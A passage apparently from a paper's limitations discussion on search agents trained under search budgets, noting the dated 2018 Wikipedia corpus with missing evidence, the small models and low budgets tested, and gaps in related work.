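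AnySearch's copy of Wikipedia may also limit what further searches could achieve. It is the same 2018 copy in which Zhao and colleagues found a lot of evidence missing. An agent trained on questions whose evidence is missing can learn that searching more is often pointless, whatever its budget.

The models in these experiments have four to eight billion parameters, and the largest budget tested is eight searches, far fewer than BrowseComp-Plus questions usually take. Liu and colleagues tested much higher budgets with larger models on the live web, but did not train them. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Lamb and colleagues trained an agent to manage a stated budget over dozens of searches, where the agent may well run out and a poor early plan can use up most of the budget.
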